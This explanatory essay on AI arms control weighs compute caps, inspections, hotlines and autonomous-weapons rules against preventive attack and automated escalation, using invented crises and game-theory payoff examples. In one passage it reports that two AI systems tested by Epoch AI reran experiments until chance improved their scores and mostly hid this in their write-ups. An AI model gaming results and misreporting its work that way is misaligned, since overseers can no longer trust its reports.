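# What AI arms control should target: the race for decisive advantage or escalation on the battlefield

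## The two dangers and the two kinds of limit

In arms control, states agree to limit which weapons they develop, how many they hold, and when they use them. For artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers two different kinds of rule. Some proposals would restrict the development of the most capable AI systems, most of which are built by private companies. Others would restrict what armed forces let AI do, from steering a patrol boat to warning of a nuclear attack.

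People who propose either kind of limit usually fear the same thing, a war between great powers, above all between the United States and China. AI could lead to such a war in two ways. A state might attack, or race ahead recklessly, because it fears that a rival's lead in AI will become decisive. Or automated forces and warning systems might turn an accident or a limited clash into a war that nobody chose. A rule that prevents one of these can fail to prevent the other.

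The AI race has two goals, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI would match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The US government now uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, as in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).) *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the argument that whoever reaches superintelligence first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its preferred outcomes on all other states and to keep that position. At the start, it matters more whether governments believe this argument than whether it is correct.

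### Two invented crises

Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals, Arden and Belmar, are both building advanced AI. Arden's spies report that AI systems now do most of the research in Belmar's largest laboratory, and that each generation of systems takes half as long to build as the one before. Arden's scientists think that within a year Belmar could find Arden's missile submarines and shoot down any missiles they fired. Belmar's president promises never to exploit such a lead. After five weeks of meetings, Arden's cabinet still cannot think of a way to hold a much stronger Belmar to that promise, so it orders a cyberattack on the laboratory's data centres. When Belmar gets them running again four days later, Arden fires missiles at them, and Belmar fires back.

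Now suppose neither of the same two countries has an AI lead worth fighting over. At 3.10 one morning, a steering fault sends one of Arden's uncrewed patrol boats into one of Belmar's in a disputed strait. Software aboard Belmar's drones classifies the collision as a ramming, and the drones sink the Arden boat. Arden's coastal battery has standing orders to return fire without waiting for an officer. It hits the drones' launch ship, which has 140 sailors aboard. Belmar's jets are in the air by 3.16. Arden's defence minister hears about this at 3.25, from an aide who correctly believes that Belmar fired first.

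Five questions separate the data-centre strike from the battle in the strait, and they work on real crises too.

1. Did anyone choose the war? Arden's cabinet chose to attack the data centres and knew what might follow. Nobody in either capital chose the battle in the strait.
2. What triggered it? Arden's cabinet acted on a forecast, a belief about next year's balance of power. In the strait the trigger was an event, and a trivial one.
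3. Who decided? Ministers ordered the data-centre strike. In the strait, the people who mattered were the officers and engineers who had written the firing rules months before, in peacetime, with no particular collision in mind.
4. How long did the decision take? Five weeks in one case. In the other, six minutes from collision to jets.
5. What information would have defused it? Arden needed to know what the laboratory was really building, and also needed some assurance about how Belmar would behave once it was stronger. Inspectors can supply the facts; the assurance is much harder. In the strait, one fact would have done: the steering failed. But somebody had to pass it on before the battery fired.

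The fifth question is probably the most useful for judging a proposal, because answering it shows what the proposal would have to deliver. The fourth is a check on the fifth, because information is much less useful if it arrives after the shooting has started.

Strategists call it inadvertent escalation when a conflict grows beyond what either side's leaders intended. The strait example shows one kind, flash escalation, in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.

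Nobody has yet fought a war of either kind over AI, and it is reasonable to doubt both scenarios. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not end a rival's AI programme, and that the United States and China would each be attacking a nuclear power. They still think a state might run the risk, especially if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. As for the strait, Horowitz observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that armed forces want their systems to work and that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a conflict. Both are good reasons to expect some caution about standing orders like Arden's, though they are weaker in a navy that expects to lose the fight if it waits.

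Real crises will also mix the two dangers. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for AI would speed up the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. Fear of a rival's lead can therefore be part of the reason the drones are in the strait. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a collision between automated vessels off its coast would raise both fears at once. In such a case, it is better to ask the five questions about each step of the crisis than about the crisis as a whole.

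### Stability, and two reasons to strike first

Nuclear strategists developed terms for some of this decades ago. In 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed to define strategic stability as a situation in which no country has anything to gain by firing nuclear weapons first (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* describes the classic version as two conditions: neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis (crisis stability), and neither has an incentive to expand its nuclear arms (arms-race stability).

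The theory of crisis stability goes back to Thomas Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, whoever fires first gains an advantage. Each side knows this, and knows that the other knows it, so each may fire only because the other might. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". It could push two states into war when relations were already near breaking, but he never held that it was the only cause of nuclear war, or even the main one.

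Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that crisis stability and arms-race stability are really one problem on different timescales. A state that worries about receiving the first blow in a crisis can do several things about it, depending on how long it has:

- In minutes or hours, it can fire first.
- In hours or days, it can put its forces on alert, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister, Lin Biao, feared an imminent Soviet attack.
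- In months, it can move weapons it already has. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike.
- Over years, it can build more weapons, or better-hidden ones.

Neither invented crisis fits this scheme exactly. Arden's fear of Belmar's laboratory belongs at the slow end, with arms races, but the theory of arms races would lead us to expect Arden to build, and it attacked instead. The battle in the strait belongs at the fast end, but it is too fast even for Schelling's account, which assumes leaders with time to be afraid. The drones were following firing rules, not responding to incentives. Horowitz's wider definition, that in a stable relationship war should come only if it is deliberate, does cover the strait. By that test the battle was clearly a failure of stability, though the data-centre strike might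 pass because it was entirely deliberate.

(The phrase also has a looser diplomatic life. At the summit of May 2026 Xi Jinping promoted a "constructive strategic stability framework", which CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* interprets largely as an attempt to prolong a trade truce and buy time. That usage has little to do with who might shoot first.)

Preventive and pre-emptive attacks are easy to confuse. A state begins a preventive war now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Arden's missile attack on the data centres was preventive. A missile attack on Belmar's airfields would have been pre-emptive if Arden's minister had ordered it at 3.25 that morning in the belief that a wider attack was minutes away. Even specialists use the words loosely (Horowitz uses both in one paragraph for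 the pressure to strike first), so it helps to check which fear a writer means.

The two dangers call for different remedies. If a government is considering a pre-emptive strike because it fears an imminent attack, accurate information that no attack is coming may be enough to dissuade it. Preventive war is harder to avert this way. A government with perfect information may still attack a rival that will soon be stronger, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem.

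Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, reduces both temptations. States get it mostly by hiding weapons, such as on submarines at sea or on mobile launchers on land. If enough weapons would survive any first strike, a state gains nothing by striking first and has no need to hurry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the Cold War reached this point, from Washington's attempt to lock in an early American advantage to the recognition, from the early 1960s, that neither side could win.

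Drones and sensor networks that use AI to recognize patterns might be able to track the launchers and submarines, and Horowitz expects that states with less confidence in their second strike will take more dangerous risks in automating their forces. Arden's scientists feared losing the submarines within a year, and an admiral who feared losing them tonight would want the battery on automatic. Some, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would defeat such tracking even by a superintelligence. But as Rendall and colleagues note, even a false fear could do damage by making states quicker to fire.

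### What there is to limit

AI is a poor subject for arms control because it is software, which anyone can copy and nobody can count from a satellite. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one, and that a state can update the code after inspectors leave.

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, is the exception. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why governments could control it. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Measured by performance, the vast majority of the chips are in relatively few large data centres. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000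 chips, which are hard to hide and expensive to assemble.

The expense also keeps the number of frontier developers low. These are the companies or state laboratories that build the most capable systems of their time. A rule that binds a handful of organisations is easier to write and enforce than one that binds every programmer. Lamberth and Scharre note that limits on large-scale compute would work even if enforcement were somewhat imperfect, because a violator would need a great many chips to gain anything by cheating.

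Limits on compute have two weaknesses, though. A finished model can run on a few chips, so a limit has to take effect before or during training. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that training requires. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. On those figures, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train now would take between about 1,700 and 33,000 a year later, for a run of the same length. Even a threefold drop each year is fast compared with the pace of treaty negotiation.

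Compute and laboratory limits restrict how much compute developers may use, or what frontier developers may build and how fast. Use restrictions govern what armed forces may let AI do, whatever systems they possess. This division predates AI. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) sorts historical agreements by stage: some deny access to a technology, some forbid making the weapon, some cap the number, and some govern only its use in war. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026, limited numbers, while the interwar rules on how submarines might sink merchant ships limited use.

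A particular weakness of limits on use is that they have to hold while people are fighting. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities, and for a while they did. Lamberth and Scharre recount that in August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A cap on what states build mainly constrains them in peacetime, when there is time to argue over a suspected breach.

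Limits on building are not simply better than limits on use, because each kind leaves one of the two dangers unaddressed. A cap on training would not have protected the sailors in the strait, because the software in those drones was probably modest and years old, and the regime that Barnett describes would let everyone keep running existing systems. A flawless code of conduct for armed drones would not have slowed Belmar's laboratory, and Arden's cabinet would have kept meeting.

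### Sorting the measures

Most proposals clearly target one danger or the other. A training cap forbids training runs above a set amount of compute, and data-centre inspection lets rivals check compliance. Both give a government in Arden's position some of what it lacked. The cap may also slightly reduce the risk of escalation, since a slower race puts less pressure on armed forces to automate.

A developer's voluntary pause addresses the same fear, but more weakly. Barnett warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and the same is presumably true of a company. A pause reassures a foreign government only if that government can see it and believes the other laboratories will pause too.

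On the military side, a treaty on autonomous weapons would target standing orders like those of Arden's battery, by restricting how forces use such weapons or by banning some outright. A pledge of human control over nuclear use is meant to keep a battle from becoming a nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, seven nuclear-armed states have made some statement of that kind, but there is no agreed definition of what it requires. Such a pledge would not reduce Arden's fear of Belmar's laboratory.

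A hotline differs from both kinds of limit because it is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anybody's forces. It can carry news about a laboratory or a boat. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and, separately, on a memorandum about crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline can pass on facts, but it could not have given Arden's cabinet the guarantee it wanted, and in the strait there would have been only six minutes to use it.

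| Measure | What it acts on | Main danger addressed | Touches both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | What developers build | Race and chosen war | Slightly, by easing pressure to automate |
| Data-centre inspection | What developers build | Race and chosen war | No |
| Developer's voluntary pause | What one developer builds | Race and chosen war | No |
| Pledge of human control over nuclear use | What armed forces do | Unintended escalation | No |
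| Autonomous-weapons treaty | What armed forces do or own | Unintended escalation | No |
| AI incident hotline | What governments tell each other | Both | Yes |

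## Working out when an AI lead gives a rival reason to race or attack

Arden's cabinet fired missiles at a laboratory. A government that fears falling behind in AI will normally try something less extreme first, most obviously speeding up its own programme. If racing looks hopeless, it may consider sabotage, and then war. Simple game theory models help to explain when a government would move from one step to the next, and therefore what a limit on AI would have to change.

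### Why both sides speed up

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if neither had. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when the race for AGI has that structure in a RAND study, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

In the model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff A. The other gets B, because it can still adopt the technology later. At equal pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system or somebody using it to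 make weapons of mass destruction.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that a head start is worth 2. (These numbers are invented, as are all the payoffs below.)

| Arden | Belmar | Arden gets, if c = 1 | Arden gets, if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
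| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 3 |

With c at 1, Arden does better to accelerate whatever Belmar does. The same is true for Belmar, so both accelerate and each ends up with 5, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. With c at 3, Arden has no reason to accelerate as long as Belmar holds back, but it still does better to accelerate if it thinks Belmar will (3 against 1). Game theorists call this a coordination game, and it has two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both accelerate. Even two very frightened governments therefore need some way to check on each other.

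That last result assumes that one reckless programme brings the whole danger and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues would like to relax this assumption in future work. If a second reckless programme doubled c from 3 to 6, Arden would get 0 by joining in and 1 by staying cautious.

Governments make this choice repeatedly, so in a longer version of the model they choose every round until AGI arrives and collect the returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Cooperation is easier if those returns are high, if AGI is probably many rounds off, if first place is not worth too much more than second, and if c is large. It also helps if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once it catches the other cheating, because the cheater then has a head start for only one round.

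Suppose again that c is 1, so both countries accelerate if they choose only once. Suppose also that AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving in each round, and that ordinary returns are the same at either pace. If Arden catches Belmar within a round, Belmar gains a tenth of 2, or 0.2, by cheating and loses 1, so cooperation holds. If Belmar can hide its acceleration for seven rounds, AGI has a 52 per cent chance of arriving in that time. The expected gain rises to 1.04, and Belmar does better by cheating. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on how quickly inspectors notice a breach. If both governments think AGI will more likely than not arrive in the next round, even inspectors who catch a cheat within one round are too slow.

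Whether a rival has reason to race also depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, copy what they can, and put it to better use. For a government that thinks this way, B is close to A (or even above it) and there is little reason to race. At the other extreme, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even towards a probable catastrophe, because they regard a loss of sovereignty as worse. In the example, this puts B far below zero. If B is −10, a head start is worth 5, and a c of 3 no longer keeps caution stable.

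### When sabotage pays

Besides racing, a country can sabotage its rival to avoid coming second. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models the United States and China as players who can also sabotage each other. Its first game is again a single prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

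Mutual sabotage is the equilibrium only if each country gains from sabotage whether or not the other does it. The saboteur must gain more from setting its rival back than it loses by carrying out the sabotage, and being the only one sabotaged must be worse than mutual sabotage. A single-round game also leaves no time for retaliation, which makes sabotage more attractive. The result may change if China would respond to an attack on a data centre by attacking something more valuable.

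Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each of these makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repetition is a little surprising, since it can make cooperation possible in the model by Abraham and colleagues. One possible reason is that players in repeated games cooperate for fear of punishment, and a country that a wonder weapon has disarmed cannot punish anybody. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's models only when they include dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation, or AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In both studies, cooperation requires that the shared danger be large and that both governments believe in it.

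### Why a promise is not enough

Arden also worried that the racing model assumes the country that comes second automatically receives B, when in reality someone stronger decides whether it does.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational states fight even though war destroys things they could have divided between them. OscarD's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) summarises Fearon's two main answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They also face commitment problems, which OscarD thinks create a particularly significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies Robert Powell's 2006 analysis of commitment problems to an American lead in AI.

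Suppose, for example, that everything Arden and Belmar will ever have to divide is worth 1, and that a tenth of it becomes available before Belmar's lead arrives. Arden's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now and will be 0.1 once the lead arrives. The winner takes whatever is left to divide, and war reduces Arden's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens.

If Arden attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits, Belmar can hand over at most the first tenth in advance. After that, Arden's threat to fight is not credible, because a one-in-ten chance of winning the remaining 0.9 is worth 0.09, less than the 0.1 that war would cost, so Belmar can keep the rest. Arden therefore gets at most 0.1 by waiting, so it attacks.

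Both of them could do better than this. If Belmar would also lose 0.1 by fighting, it too can expect only 0.4 from war, while an even split would give each side 0.5. Belmar would be willing to promise Arden half. But Arden would have to collect at least 0.4 of that 0.5 after Belmar had gained its lead, when Belmar would have no reason to hand it over.

If Belmar's lead took longer to arrive, so that half the total became available before then, Belmar could give Arden its 0.5 in advance and Arden would have no reason to attack. A limit that only slows a laboratory down can therefore remove a reason for war, even if nobody can say what will happen after the limit expires.

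Nuclear weapons make an even bigger difference. If retaliation raises the damage from war to 0.6, attacking yields 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and Arden does better to wait even if Belmar gives it nothing. This assumes that getting nothing is the worst outcome of waiting. Patell and Guest consider the fear that a state with a decisive lead would threaten its rivals' survival, which they call "trampling". A government that expected this might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. In the example, Arden would attack if it rated waiting at −0.2, because attacking yields −0.1.

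Sabotage falls somewhere in between. Let a cyberattack on Belmar's data centres cost 0.05 and work half the time, and let it preserve an even split when it works. Half the time Arden gets 0.5, half the time it is back to waiting for 0.1, and it has paid 0.05, so it can expect 0.25. That is much better than waiting. Of course, the cyberattack may itself set off the war that costs 0.6. If the war leaves the division of the stakes otherwise unchanged, each percentage point of risk takes 0.006 off the 0.25, and sabotage beats waiting as long as the chance of war is below a quarter. (If the war also gave Arden an even chance of taking everything, the threshold would be three in eight.)

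| What Arden does | Payoff if war costs 0.1 | Payoff if war costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks now | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Waits | 0.1 at most | 0.1 at most |
| Sabotages, with no risk of war | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sabotages, with one chance in four of war | 0.225 | 0.1 |

In this example, nuclear weapons therefore remove the case for open attack but leave most of the case for sabotage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance, relies on sabotage remaining worthwhile. If we add racing to the table, and a crash programme also carries a penalty of 0.05, Arden would do better to race than to sabotage if it thought it had a better than even chance of keeping up. Sabotage is more likely from a state that is too far behind to catch up but can still act before its rival's lead becomes decisive.

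### Making restraint believable

Belmar's president promised not to exploit a lead, and nobody in Arden believed it. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could make a more believable promise, and they find two difficulties. First, the United States might stake its reputation or a great deal of money on keeping its word, but AI could make it so rich and powerful that the loss would hardly matter. Second, its intentions can change, because officials leave office and those who stay may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited.

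The United States might reassure rivals by making it difficult or impossible for itself to trample them, but some of the more effective mechanisms would need technology that does not exist yet. Rivals are not reassured by the fact that private companies are developing AI, either. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers wrote about the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

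Patell and Guest are still not pessimistic, because a real cabinet would be much less certain than Arden's. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the rival is on course to get one, or that the rival would use it to trample the other side. Suppose Arden gives each of these an even chance of being true, independently of the others, so that the chance of all three is one in eight. If Arden gets 0.1 in that case and an even split otherwise, waiting is worth 0.45, more than the 0.4 it could expect from even the less destructive war. Under these assumptions, attacking becomes better than waiting only once the chance of being trampled passes one in four. The same threshold applies to sabotage, even with no risk of war.

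A reassurance only has to lower a nervous government's estimate of the risk from, say, one in three to one in five, and several imperfect measures together might do that.

### The four variables

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) addresses many of the same questions without invented numbers. Its framework has four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, what a state would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes these variables from the paper's later version.

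**The expected shift.** Leaders feel the most pressure to attack when they believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a lagging state has time to catch up. In Arden's case, the expected shift covers both the drop from 0.5 to 0.1 and the fact that only a tenth came due before it.

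Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI in which states misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps has a point about private information, the first of Fearon's two reasons for war. But speed worsens the second, the commitment problem, because it leaves the stronger side less time to make irreversible concessions. Inspection would reduce uncertainty at any speed, so it seems a better way to prevent misjudgment than a faster race.

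**Whether an attack would work.** Mueller lists many possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves and the people who build them. The means of attack range from missiles to assassination. The later version of Burdette and Demelash's study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Mueller is more cautious about the value of defences, because they are often expensive, most of the money has to be spent in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever the defender has left unprotected.

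Dispersing data centres would presumably make them harder to inspect as well as harder to destroy, which would be a problem for anyone who hopes to cap compute. It also conflicts with reassuring a rival by leaving one's own data centres open to attack, since, as Mueller observes, a state cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take resilience further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to be able to withstand whatever AI-enabled forces an adversary develops, whoever wins the race. A government confident it could do this would have less reason to attack than Arden, because its prospects after losing the race would be better.

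**Deterring an attack.** The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably do much to discourage a large missile attack on either country's AI industry. Mueller is sure that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to bring nuclear retaliation, but nobody knows in advance where that threshold lies. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous is hard to deter with any threat, although an attack small enough to conceal may achieve less.

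Threatening to retaliate in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race. That state may be willing to see both AI programmes damaged, because its own is the weaker one. The leader would then have to threaten something else its rival values, and the rival may doubt that the leader would carry out the threat.

Leaders who expect to fight a rival eventually, or to face intolerable demands once the rival is stronger, have less to lose by fighting now. Mueller's example is Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. A compute treaty does little directly to reduce this kind of hostility, though years of inspections without an unpleasant surprise might.

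Thirty years after the paper on bargaining, Fearon gives nuclear-armed states a reason to worry less. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with its enemies' economies, and the United States has thousands more warheads. Yet the North's weapons keep it quite secure from invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side that cares more can outbid the other by accepting more risk. If so, a weaker Arden would keep a good deal more than nothing, provided that Belmar's lead did not allow Belmar to disarm it.

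### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios and concluded that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions but changes preventive "war" to preventive "attacks" in the comparison. The new word better fits sabotage, which may never become a war.

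The worked example suggests an explanation for the second conclusion, which may seem odd because the state with the monopoly is the one that feels safe. Suppose Belmar already has AGI and Arden is about to catch up. Belmar's chance of winning a war is 0.9 now, and once Arden has caught up they will split everything evenly. If Belmar waits, it can keep the first tenth and half the rest, which comes to 0.55. If it attacks and loses 0.6 to Arden's nuclear retaliation, it gets only 0.3, so it should wait. But Belmar has an AI lead, which Arden lacked, and that lead might blunt the retaliation. If it halves the loss to 0.3, attacking yields 0.6 and beats waiting.

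The leader probably also has to guess less. Arden's cabinet had to act on a forecast about a technology nobody had built, whereas a state with AGI knows what it has and what it would mean for a rival to get it.

Arms control has to address a danger that continues after one state wins the race, because either the leader or the laggard might attack. Measures to reassure the laggard, such as letting it inspect the leading laboratories, are therefore not enough. The leader also needs some reason to tolerate a rival that is catching up.

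### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are nuclear. Mueller notes that states have used or considered nearly all the same methods, from air strikes to assassination, against countries developing nuclear weapons.

In 1963 and 1964, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, raised the Chinese programme with Khrushchev in Moscow in July 1963 and got no encouragement. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change enough to justify high military risks. That September, Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Burdette and Demelash's variables fit this case well, because officials expected a modest shift in power and potentially serious consequences from an attack, and doubted they could find and destroy all the sites.

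Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 was different in nearly every respect. Israeli leaders thought that an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's existence, the target was a single reactor that had not yet started up, and Iraq was already fighting Iran. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in one raid, but Iraq still wanted a bomb and spent the rest of the 1980s trying to build one in secret.

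In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. The United States joined in with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran had built the Fordow plant inside a mountain, out of reach of Israel's bombs, which made an attack more difficult but also gave Israel a reason to want a stronger partner. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days.

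Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when its nuclear sites were bombed. The Soviet Union hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal, but did not carry it out. The one clear case of a monopoly on a weapon that looked decisive is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb. Some Americans argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but Truman did not start one. Though only one case, this is evidence against the view that a country with such a monopoly will fight to keep it. Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often such attacks happen, because people forget the many programmes that nobody seriously considered bombing.

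A clash between the United States and China over AI would be more like 1969 than 1981 in the harm it risked. The better precedent may be Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz and came to light in 2010. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. It set Iran's enrichment back for a time and did not start a war. If either the United States or China moves against the other's AI programme, it will probably try similar sabotage first, and the other side may spend weeks working out whether it has suffered an attack or a fault.

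## Judging whether AI could deliver a decisive advantage

Arden's cabinet went to war because its scientists thought that Belmar's laboratory would soon make Arden's nuclear weapons useless. For them to be right, four things would have to happen:

1. A small lead in AI grows into a large one, because AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems.
2. The leading state turns its better AI into new weapons or overwhelming industrial output.
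3. It uses these to reduce its rival's nuclear retaliation to a level it is willing to suffer.
4. It finishes before the rival catches up or interferes.

The best-known argument that AI could deliver a decisive advantage is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM. The paper argues that any state is unlikely to complete all four steps because rivals would sabotage the attempt. But the threat of sabotage makes sense only if the first three steps are plausible enough to frighten those rivals.

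### Whether a small lead would grow

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Suppose Belmar's AI systems take over its research six months before Arden's do. In those six months, Belmar makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. By the time Arden's systems take over, Belmar's lead has grown from six months of progress to five years.

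But a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do nearly all of the work. If AI did nine tenths of it instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster. If people still had to do a third, research would go at most three times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly.

AI has improved fastest at the engineering. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), these tasks would take a skilled person about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes by 2024 and about 12 hours by early 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

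AI is much weaker at coming up with new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a model. Human researchers had recently published such a method, too late for either system to have seen it.

Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for the slowness of its method, apparently by copying older techniques. Both systems also reran near-identical experiments until they got a better score by luck, and their write-ups mostly hid this. Newer systems that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

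This was a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes from two case studies that agents make progress mainly where success is easy to verify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

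AI already speeds up AI research, but people still supply many of the ideas and have to check the results, which rules out anything like a tenfold speed-up for now. AI is improving quickly enough that it would be rash to count on this limit lasting long.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the leading state would probably lose control of the systems it produced if it let automated research run at full speed. Nobody would then gain a decisive advantage, but that would do little to reassure Arden.

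### From better AI to better weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes two ways better AI adds to national power. The first is economic. If AI agents can do skilled work, a country with more AI chips in effect has more workers. The second is military, and the paper distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would upset deterrence too, perhaps because the leading state could find every submarine or shoot down every missile.

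Software cannot do most of this alone. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, points out that AGI would be information technology, which has military effects only when somebody connects it to hardware or infrastructure. James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes the related point that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained units, and thousands of small decisions that people and organisations disagree about.

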